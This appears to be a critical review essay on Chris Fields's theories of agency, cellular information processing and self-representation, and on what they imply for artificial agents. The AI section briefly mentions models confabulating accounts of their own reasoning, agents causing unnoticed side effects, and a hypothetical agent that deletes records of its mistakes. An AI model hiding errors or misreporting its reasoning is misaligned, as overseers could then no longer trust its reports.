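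A biologist could at least count compartments, but Φ is a generous criterion, since a few logic gates wired in a loop can have a positive value. The predictions about bacteria concern what a bacterium can *detect*, and saying that it experiences what it detects is a further step. Fields and colleagues support that step by pointing out that nobody has found a break in evolution below which organisms clearly lack awareness. But the lack of a clear break doesn't show that all organisms are aware, just as children differ from adults even though nobody can name the day on which a child becomes an adult. Some of the predictions were already familiar facts, such as that unused memories fade, so they hardly test the theory.

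The paper's definition of a self is more useful for telling a cell from a rock. A self monitors its energy supply, physiological condition and intactness, and responds when any of these departs from a set point. *E. coli* does all of this. It makes enzymes to digest the food available, has a general response to stresses such as heat, and cuts up the DNA of invading viruses. A rock does none of these things, although it satisfies both of the theory's assumptions. A microbiologist can check for each of these abilities without settling what a bacterium feels.

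### The flatworms with two heads

The best-known evidence for goals in body shape comes from Levin's laboratory. Planarian flatworms can regrow a whole body from a fragment. For *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients* (2017), Durant, Morokuma, Fields and colleagues cut off the heads and tails of genetically identical worms and kept the trunks in octanol for three days. Octanol blocks gap junctions, the channels through which neighbouring cells pass electrical signals. About 25% of the trunks grew a head at each end, 72% grew into normal-looking worms and about 3% were malformed.

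When the team cut the normal-looking worms again in plain water, weeks after the octanol had washed out, 23% of 155 grew two heads. The team had at first assumed that the drug hadn't affected these worms. Two-headed worms grew two heads every time the team recut them in water. The normal-looking worms had ordinary tails by every anatomical and genetic marker the team tried, and their stem cells were in the usual places. But a voltage-sensitive dye showed that in the worms that went on to grow two heads, the tail had a voltage pattern like a head's.

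The team then changed the voltage deliberately. They recut 102 two-headed worms in a drug that blocks an ion pump and makes the inside of cells more negative. Of these, 34% grew back with one head, and their descendants stayed that way through at least four more rounds of cutting. This result is much stronger evidence than the dye alone, which shows only the outermost layers of cells, but it doesn't exclude other causes acting alongside voltage. *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* lists several other ways to produce two heads, including drugs that disturb serotonin and dopamine signalling.

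A brief disturbance can move a worm's body into a different lasting state without changing its genes, and this state affects what the worm grows next time. Tufts University's *Researchers reveal bioelectric patterns guiding worms’ regenerative body plan after injury* (2017) calls the voltage pattern a kind of "pattern memory". That is fair if memory means a lasting trace of the past that affects the future, but a light switch also has memory in that sense. The word "goal" requires more than such a trace. Regeneration stops when the body is complete, even after many different cuts, which suggests that some process corrects errors. But the experiment doesn't show that the worm compares its body with a stored picture of the right one.

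The fixed ratio is even evidence against a stored picture of a two-headed worm. The altered worms that look normal seem to regenerate at random, growing one head about three times in four whenever someone cuts them. In Durant and colleagues' own model, this happens because a signal that normally keeps regeneration from being random has broken down, so the worms have lost a memory rather than acquired a new one.

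Levin has since suggested that bodies and minds draw on patterns in a "Platonic space". His papers with Fields on cells and navigation do not use that idea or commit Fields to it.

### Biologists who would drop the word

In *Biological agency* (2024), DiFrisco and Gawne call the idea that all organisms have agency theoretically unsound and unsupported by current biology. They are responding to the claim that neither physiological and developmental mechanisms nor natural selection can explain agency. In *The intellectual vacuity of attributing “agency” and “purpose” to organisms*, a 2024 post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, Jerry Coyne complains about the money that the John Templeton Foundation spends on such research, including one grant of more than $14.6 million.

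DiFrisco and Gawne's main charge does not fully apply to Fields, because he thinks agency is physical at every level and never says that mechanisms cannot explain it. A biologist can also deny that evolution has goals while accepting that it has produced animals that have them. Fields and Levin come closer to the view the critics object to when they suggest that evolution itself "may not be completely blind".

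The critics can also ask what the word "agency" adds. Fields and Levin say that claims about goals are engineering claims, to be judged by how much prediction and control they provide. By that standard the flatworms are their best case, because the team picked a drug to change the voltage and it changed the number of heads. But the prediction came from a hypothesis about voltage, and a physiologist who had never heard of agency could have chosen the same drug for the same reason. The agency view might still deserve credit for leading people to look for such switches, but that claim is about what inspires good research and is much harder to test.

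### Can a cell afford to be classical?

Fields and Levin propose another candidate for what makes life special. It starts with Landauer's principle, which says that recording a bit takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. *Omnipresent Maxwell's demons orchestrate information management in living cells* puts this at about 3% of the energy a cell gets from one molecule of ATP, its usual fuel.

In *Metabolic limits on classical information processing by biological cells*, Fields and Levin (2021) ask whether a cell has enough energy to keep all its proteins in classical states, with definite shapes and positions. An average human cell uses about 1.5 × 10⁻¹² watts, enough to process 5 × 10⁸ bits a second. They allow about 1,000 bits for the shape of each protein, or 2 × 10¹² bits for the whole cell, and another 8 × 10¹⁰ bits for the proteins' positions. They multiply these two totals to get 1.6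 × 10²³ bits. At 5 × 10⁸ bits a second, the cell could update its state once in ten million years.

They conclude that cells are classical only at their membranes and internal boundaries, and that the chemistry in between is quantum information processing, which uses no energy as long as it is reversible. In support, they estimate that a human cell has 10⁵ to 10⁶ proteins in its outer membrane. If each protein encoded one bit a thousand times a second, together they would use about as much energy as the cell can supply.

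The multiplication is a mistake. Numbers of *states* multiply, but bits add. Three coins can land in 8 ways and four coins in 16, so together they can land in 128 ways, and it takes seven bits to record the result, not twelve. Adding the bits gives very different times for one complete update:

| Cell | Bits for shape | Bits for place | Bits affordable per second | Time if the bits multiply | Time if they add |
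|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proteobacterium | 2.6 × 10⁹ | 3.6 × 10⁷ | 6.7 × 10⁶ | about 450 years | about 6.5 minutes |
| Average human cell | 2 × 10¹² | 8 × 10¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁸ | about 10 million years | about 70 minutes |
| Cortical neuron | 2 × 10¹² | 8 × 10¹⁰ | 2.5 × 10¹¹ | about 20,000 years | about 8 seconds |

This alone doesn't make the classical model of the cell workable. Signals inside cells operate at around a thousand cycles a second, and at that rate an average human cell still falls short by a factor of about four million. Fields and Levin note that no cell they examined could update even its proteins' shapes once a second.

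The more serious objection is that a cell doesn't have to supply this energy at all. *Landauer Bound in the Context of Minimal Physical Principles* (Bormashenko, 2024) explains that the bound applies to irreversible changes in stored information, such as merging two computational paths into one. Staying in a definite state is not such a change, just as a book doesn't use power to keep its words. Fields and Levin count the energy needed to rewrite every bit on every cycle, as though the cell were a computer refreshing its whole memory. But heat from a protein's surroundings jostles it about, and the cell's metabolism doesn't have to provide the energy for that motion.

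Others apply the bound to a narrower set of operations. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* uses it to find the least power a cell needs to copy its genes. Copying the 4.6 million letters of *E. coli*'s DNA, at two bits each, takes at least about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, roughly the energy a typical proteobacterium uses in a second and a half. In *Dissipation during the Gating Cycle of the Bacterial Mechanosensitive Ion Channel*, Çetiner, Raz and colleagues (2023) report that copying DNA and making proteins take about ten times their minimum energy. They also found that one of *E. coli*'s pressure valves comes close to the bound when it switches slowly.

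The standard theory of decoherence predicts that proteins lose their quantum behaviour almost at once. Fields and Levin themselves estimate that a protein in water loses it in about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ seconds at a scale of one nanometre. They object that such estimates treat collisions with water molecules as independent, although the water around proteins is highly structured, and that the estimates don't explain how coherence leaves the cell. These are fair questions about the models, but they don't show that coherence stays inside the cell and helps it function.

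Egg white is another problem for the argument. It is full of proteins but has almost no metabolism, so by the same reasoning it would have too little energy for its proteins to be classical. Fields could accept that, since he thinks the inside of any system may be quantum. But then quantum processing would occur in egg white as much as in a living cell, which would count against Fields and Levin's speculation that exceeding the classical limits may be part of the definition of life.

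They do propose a test. If the bulk of a cell is coherent, two daughter cells might stay entangled for a while after the parent divides. Experimenters would separate them, disturb the chemistry in each and look for correlations that violate a Bell inequality, a limit on how strongly two separate things can be correlated if their only connection is a shared past. In 2021, Fields and Levin wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had done this experiment.

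The experiment would be hard to interpret. Sister cells inherit the same molecules and often move in mirror image, so ordinary correlations between them are expected. Fields and Levin also expect that disturbing one cell will affect the behaviour of its isolated sister, but entanglement cannot do this because quantum theory doesn't allow it to carry a signal. An experimenter who watched only the second cell would therefore see nothing unusual. To find evidence of entanglement, experimenters would have to choose the treatments independently and compare both cells' records over many pairs.

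### What prediction costs

Fields, Goldstein and Sandved-Smith (2024), in *Making the Thermodynamic Cost of Active Inference Explicit*, use Landauer's principle in a way that doesn't depend on cells being mostly quantum. They distinguish variational free energy from thermodynamic free energy, which is fuel. They also answer an old objection to Friston, that a creature trying to avoid surprise should sit in a dark room for ever. They argue that it would starve there, and that no creature can make its future predictable by running out of food.

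They write the energy that a QRF uses as

Ξ = *f*(*n*) β *k*ʙ*T*

where *n* is the number of boundary bits it handles. The function *f*(*n*) equals *n* if the computation is perfectly reversible until it writes its answer, and is larger otherwise. As before, β is at least ln 2 and rises with inefficiency. Handling eight bits therefore costs at least 8 × 3 × 10⁻²¹, or 2.4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules.

A system that takes in fuel and information through the same part of its boundary disturbs what it is trying to observe. The less efficient it is, the more energy it must draw through every bit, and the greater the disturbance. It does better to use some of the boundary for fuel and the rest for delicate measurement. Cells do this with separate pathways for metabolism and signals, and animals do it with mouths and eyes. A rock, by contrast, warms and cools over its whole surface. Researchers could look for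 this physical difference, and it explains why it might matter that an agent treats some of its boundary bits differently from others.

An organism could get more information, memory and fuel by interacting more strongly with its surroundings, but this would put its boundary at greater risk. Fields and colleagues expect carnivores and explorers to live close to the limit of what their boundaries can withstand, and plants in a stable climate to stay well away from it. This fits common knowledge about plants and carnivores, but the paper gives no measurements for either. To test the idea, someone would have to estimate the risks for several species and predict something less familiar.

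### How many cells become one animal

In the 2024 paper, Fields and colleagues call a system "atomic" if one can describe it as using a single QRF, and prove that only composite systems can control where their energy goes. The proof is short because the definition already fixes how an atomic system uses energy. It follows that a creature that doesn't have enough energy to run all its QRFs at once has to run them in turn, so it needs separate compartments and something to distribute fuel among them. The distributor would compete with the other parts if it could observe the outside world directly. Fields and colleagues therefore give it control of all the fuel and let it learn about the world only through the parts it supplies.

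Fields and Levin describe how an embryo comes to have such parts. Once two cells differ, each is harder for the other to predict, and they have something to communicate about. The outer cells protect and feed the inner ones, which often supply information in return, and neurons specialize in supplying it. The larger system then shapes the conditions around its cells so that each one helps to build a limb or a kidney by doing what is locally easiest. Levin's *Bioelectric networks* describes the result as nested dolls, with every level solving its own problems.

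The flatworms offer some support for this, since blocking the connections between cells changed the form of the whole animal. One piece of a treated worm could even end up with two heads while the piece next to it had one. The experiment shows that body shape depends on communication between cells, but not that the cells and the animal each have goals.

A separate question, known as the combination problem, is whether many small awarenesses could add up to one large one. Fields and colleagues say that this question is badly posed. They argue that two QRFs in one system combine if they commute, while QRFs in different systems face different surroundings and cannot combine. They say a body has a single subject because bodies that fail to hold together don't survive. This explains why cells coordinate, but if each cell is aware, it doesn't explain why the animal is aware as well.

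### What a signal means to a bacterium

In this account, information is meaningful to a cell if it affects what the cell does, and it can do this only when compared with some standard. The CheY level is one such standard, and the resting voltage of a cell membrane is another. The same voltage counts as high or low depending on the resting level, so experimenters who shift the resting level also change what the voltage means to the cell.

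A thermostat satisfies this definition too, but it seems unable to be wrong by its own standard. If it misreads the temperature, the householder gets cold but the thermostat is unharmed. *E. coli* swims towards D-fucose, a sugar related to galactose, but can't use it as food, and a bacterium that kept doing so would starve. Because the paper ties the self to set points that a cell must maintain to survive, Fields can call this a mistake by the bacterium's own standard. A rock has no such standard because it doesn't have to do anything to remain a rock.

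## What does the account imply for artificial agents?

Fields's formalism doesn't require an observer to be alive, so a computer qualifies as easily as a bacterium. But a rock qualifies too, so this tells us little about AI. It matters more whether an artificial system could have needs, direct its attention or know itself. Fields has touched on all three, in conversation or in technical papers.

### Machines with feelings

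Solms belongs to a team that is building an artificial agent with what he considers rudimentary feelings. He described it to Fields in their Thoughtforms Life conversation. The agent is a program in a virtual world, where it has to breathe, find energy and rest to repair damage from collisions. These needs compete, because the agent has to keep going back for oxygen on its way to a source of energy and can't look for energy while it rests. Since meeting one need doesn't meet the others, the agent must keep track of each one separately, and Solms thinks the states that do this "just are feelings".

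Fields called engineering such a system a strategy well worth pursuing, but he did not say that this agent feels anything. He said that whoever builds one will still have to convince other people, and he expected generational change rather than argument to settle the matter. He found it equally plausible that people might convince themselves they had already built such a system. A generation that grows up believing machines are sentient could still be wrong.

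Solms also wants to put people in a virtual copy of the agent's world, to see whether they feel worse when the agent, judging by its internal numbers, should feel worse. Fields suggested that researchers could easily collect such data from video-game players. The data would show how people feel when they run short of simulated oxygen, but not whether the agent feels anything. Solms accepts that no behaviour could prove that an agent has feelings.

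In Thoughtforms Life's *Conversation between Joscha Bach, Chris Fields, and Michael Levin*, from June 2024, Bach, a cognitive scientist, calls a language model a "radically Fristonian machine" because its training minimises prediction error. He thinks consciousness instead maximises coherence. Fields asked whether there was any operational difference between the two. When Bach answered that language models become almost coherent only after training on the entire internet, Fields replied that most people are not coherent all the time either. His reply is a good reason not to dismiss language models for incoherence alone, but it isn't a claim that they are conscious. Fields gives no view on AI risk or governance in either conversation.

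Bach's description fits the training of a language model better than its use. Training reduces the average surprisal of the next word. Once the model is in use, though, its weights usually stay fixed. It also doesn't have to predict anything correctly to go on existing, because its operators supply the electricity.

Fields told Bach and Levin that planning for the future requires a certain amount of complexity, though he wouldn't say how much. He said that ideally one would look at a system's ability to act on its environment for its own future benefit. An AI agent that writes notes to a file and reads them an hour later is acting on its environment. It is harder to judge whether the agent does this for its own benefit, since the notes help it finish somebody else's task.

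### The cost of switching attention

An agent with several ways of observing and acting can rarely use them all at once. *E. coli* makes the enzymes for a sugar only when it detects that sugar, and the gene networks for different sugars inhibit one another. Switching sugars takes energy because the cell has to turn on one network and overcome the inhibition from another. In *Control flow in active inference systems*, Fields, Fabrocini and colleagues (2023) treat attention in general as switching between QRFs, which takes energy. They point to similar competition in human vision, as when a line drawing of a cube seems to flip between two orientations.

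The penalty for switching means an agent tends to carry on with what it is doing. Suppose its present way of looking gives a prediction error of 0.3, another would give 0.1, and the penalty is 0.25 in the same units. The improvement of 0.2 is less than the penalty, so the agent doesn't switch. If its present error rose to 0.4, it would switch, and it wouldn't switch back until the old way was better by more than 0.25.

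In active inference, an agent compares its options by the free energy it expects from each. Expected free energy combines risk, which reflects how much the agent would have to revise its beliefs, with ambiguity, which reflects how poorly it expects to explain its readings. Such an agent will sometimes gather information before it pursues anything else, because this can reduce ambiguity, as looking for lost keys under a streetlamp does.

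Fields and colleagues then prove that one can write any such control system as a tensor network. A tensor is a table of numbers with any number of dimensions, and a tensor network replaces one large table with several small ones that share some of their indices. A full table for ten yes-or-no variables has 1,024 entries. If the variables form a chain in which each is directly linked only to its neighbours, nine tables of four entries are enough, for a total of 36 numbers. According to the proof, an agent can pick out distinct objects or features in its surroundings if and only if its control system breaks up in this way. To perceive objects as having parts, it needs a hierarchy of such networks.

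The proof is very general, because any sequence of steps can be written as a chain of tables. That makes tensor networks useful for classifying designs, but it doesn't show which design will work. Fields and colleagues also trained two small neural networks as illustrations. One learned to step through ten states and return to the start, and the other learned the same cycle plus three shorter ones that skip states. Both reached 100% accuracy, but they were meant to memorise their training data, and a tag specified which cycle the second network should follow. Neither network had to determine when to switch, and switching carried no penalty.

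"Attention" in a language model is different from attention in Fields's account, because the model computes weights for all the available words together, and giving a high weight to one word takes no more computation than giving it to another. A closer parallel is an AI agent that can either read a file or run a test, both of which take time and computing power. Fields's account implies that the agent should sometimes stick with a worse source of information, but so does any theory of decisions that considers the resources each option uses.

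### Deep networks as a limit of quantum ones

*Sequential measurements, TQFTs, and TQNNs* (Fields, Glazebrook and Marcianò, 2022) represents QRFs in a way that also covers ordinary neural networks. It treats a metre stick as 1,001 tick marks, each of which outputs "yes" for one length and "no" for all others. A network that sorts pictures has similar outputs, perhaps one for cats and one for dogs. The 10-centimetre mark can also guide a saw, so a QRF can prepare a state as well as measure one.

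Marcianò, a physicist, has worked with Fields and others to explain why deep networks generalise, meaning that they do well on examples that were not in their training data. These networks are large enough to memorise their training data, even when the labels are assigned at random. Older theory suggested that networks this large should do badly on new examples, yet they often do well when trained on correct labels.

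Marcianò, Chen and colleagues (2022) propose in *Deep Neural Networks as the Semi-classical Limit of Topological Quantum Neural Networks* that deep neural networks pick up topological features of the data. Topology studies properties that survive stretching and bending, such as the number of holes in a shape. A figure 8 usually has two holes however untidily someone writes it, so a network that counted holes could recognise 8s it had never seen. It would need other information to tell a 6 from a 9, and the theory includes metric parameters alongside the topological ones.

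An ordinary network takes its input through a fixed set of layers. A topological quantum neural network instead adds up every possible route from input to output, through any number of layers, just as Richard Feynman's version of quantum mechanics adds up every path a particle could take. Each path contributes a complex number,

exp(*iS*/ħ)

where *S* is the path's action, a quantity that physicists calculate from the motion along it, and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. When *S* is large compared with ħ, the contributions of most paths cancel out. Those that remain lie close to the classical path, where small changes of route hardly alter *S*. Marcianò and colleagues identify the trained deep network with this classical path. They also match minimising the action with keeping the network's weights small, which other researchers had already linked to good generalisation.

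Fields and his co-authors say that their account of generalisation rests on a conjecture. Its strongest support is a derivation of the perceptron, a very simple neural network, as the limit of one particular quantum network. They argue that joining perceptrons together extends the result to networks with many layers. But even if every deep network is such a limit, the quantum theory may not explain why deep networks generalise. Newton's mechanics, for example, is a limit of quantum mechanics, but a clockmaker doesn't need quantum mechanics to explain why a pendulum clock runs slow. An explanation of generalisation would let us predict, from a network and its training data, how many mistakes the network will make on new examples. The correspondence also doesn't mean that today's models, which run on ordinary chips, do any quantum computing.

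### What a system can know about itself

Fields has discussed introspection in natural and synthetic agents with Friston, Solms and Thomas Pollak, in a conversation that Levin published. In *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*, Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024) argue formally that no system can fully observe, represent or control its own internal processes. They use "representation" to mean any description recorded as classical data.

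Suppose a QRF reads eight bits. Specifying how it sorts the 256 possible patterns takes many more than eight bits. For a simple decision tree that reads *m* bits, Fields and his co-authors say the number grows as *m*² log₂ *m*, which is 192 when *m* is 8. The QRF therefore can't take in its own specification through its eight-bit window. A second QRF that monitors the first can't read all the bits that the first one reads, and it can't take in its own specification either. They conclude that adding layers of self-monitoring will never make a system's model of itself complete, and that one part of a system cannot precisely control another part or find out what made that other part change its behaviour.

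The counting argument doesn't fully support these conclusions. A system with an eight-bit window can take in 192 bits over 24 readings if it has somewhere to store them. Programmers can also write a program that prints its own code, so a system can contain a full description of its own program. But it can't keep a full record of an arbitrary current state in a spare part of itself, because the part has fewer bits than the whole. One part can also control another reliably without understanding it, as a thermostat controls a boiler.

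Fields and colleagues have a stronger argument when they rely on Moore's theorem about black boxes. A system that learns about itself only from its inputs and outputs can never be certain that its self-model is right. They accept that such a system can still have a rough self-model and learn it with outside help.

They apply the theorem to neural networks. During training, a network alternates between processing examples and adjusting its weights, and a switch outside the network controls which it does. They say that no network can represent to itself whether it is in training. They argue that feeding it the switch's position would make no difference, because that signal never changes within either mode. This seems wrong for language models. A model that has learned how companies train AI could read in its instructions that a conversation will serve as training data, or it could guess this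 from the style of the questions, and even a mistaken guess would be a representation.

They also expect networks to confabulate, or invent plausible explanations of their own behaviour, as people do. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson found that people asked to explain their behaviour often relied on commonly shared theories rather than its actual causes. However, an incomplete self-model can be accurate about what it represents. A fuel gauge represents very little of a car, but it is usually right about the fuel. The theorem therefore gives no estimate of how often a model's account of its reasoning is true, and only experiments can supply one. Unlike the observer in the theorem, engineers can inspect every weight in a network, but there are too many weights to make sense of.

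### Does the frame problem predict failure?

Dietrich and Fields argued that a finite agent that sees only part of its surroundings can't be sure it has listed every side effect of its actions. A coding agent that renames a function, for instance, may not know about a program in another department that uses the old name. This might seem to imply that AI agents will fail on long tasks, where side effects have more time to accumulate.

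METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models could complete tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours, with a 50% success rate. This doesn't contradict the argument, which is that no general method always works. The halting problem has no general solution either, yet programmers routinely prove that particular programs halt. Fields told Bach and Levin that people handle undecidable problems with heuristics, and gave the frame problem as an example.

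METR's figure is for tasks with checkable answers, and a check catches only the side effects that its author thought of. The figure is strong evidence that the frame problem doesn't stop machines from doing long and complicated work, but it doesn't measure how much unnoticed damage they do. To measure that, researchers could give people and AI agents the same job in a system full of hidden dependencies and count how often each breaks something that the instructions didn't mention. Fields's argument implies that neither can guarantee a perfect record, but not that the machines will do worse.

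### Growing an artificial organism

Certain early embryos can be cut in half and each half will grow into a complete animal, a capacity biologists call regulative development. In *Regulative development as a model for origin of life and artificial life studies* (2023), Fields and Levin propose it as a guide to making artificial organisms. They argue that an environment can predict a system better by pushing it towards more complex forms with larger-scale behaviour. On this view, an engineer who designs artificial life is another environment that pushes systems in this way. The engineer would start with parts that can already maintain themselves and arrange the conditions under which they assemble.

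Training a neural network is similar in that engineers choose the data and the measure of success, and an algorithm adjusts the weights. But the network's units have no needs of their own, and nothing makes them rebuild the network if half of it disappears. A system can also be predictable without being safe, as an AI agent would be if it always deleted the records of its mistakes.

In a 2022 essay on LessWrong, a forum where many researchers discuss AI alignment, Roman Leventov used regulative development and the scale-free account of agency to make predictions about AI. The predictions are Leventov's, not Fields's.

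### Are organisms different in kind?

In *VAEs Are Energy-Based Models?* (2026), an episode of the AI podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, the researcher Jeff Beck argued that an agent and a rock have the same mathematical structure, because both follow a policy that turns inputs into outputs. Fields's formalism is similarly permissive, and so is the inner screen model of consciousness he developed with Ramstead, Friston and others. Applying that model means looking for boundaries inside a system where one part writes information and another reads it. A layered neural network constantly passes data from part to part, so if any such boundary counts, the network would have many.

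Friston is more cautious about machines. In Machine Learning Street Talk's *Karl Friston* (2025), he doubts that present computers could be conscious. He suggests that consciousness may need "mortal" computation, in which the mind can't be separated from the body that runs it. A language model's weights, by contrast, can be run on any suitable machine.

The philosopher Kathryn Nave and the biologist Johannes Jaeger think that organisms differ from machines in kind. In *A Drive to Survive* (2025), Nave argues that the free energy principle describes things that stay within a stable set of states, whereas a living thing constantly remakes its own parts and processes. It has something at stake because it will fall apart if it stops. Jaeger argues in *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) that an algorithm works on problems that somebody has already defined. An organism has to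 work out for itself what is relevant, and it can do so because it has to keep producing itself. Fields, by contrast, thinks that this problem of relevance, the frame problem, limits organisms and machines alike, and that both get by with rules of thumb.

The best reply to them separates what a system can do from whether anything matters to it. An AI agent doesn't have to make its own parts to find the relevant file among thousands or to do serious harm. Self-production may still determine whether the agent has interests of its own. Fields can accept much of this, since he and his co-authors define a self as something that monitors and maintains its energy supply and condition. He would add that self-maintenance is a physical process, so engineers might be able to build it. A robot that found its own power and repaired its own joints would meet much of his definition, but Jaeger would also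 want it to make itself.
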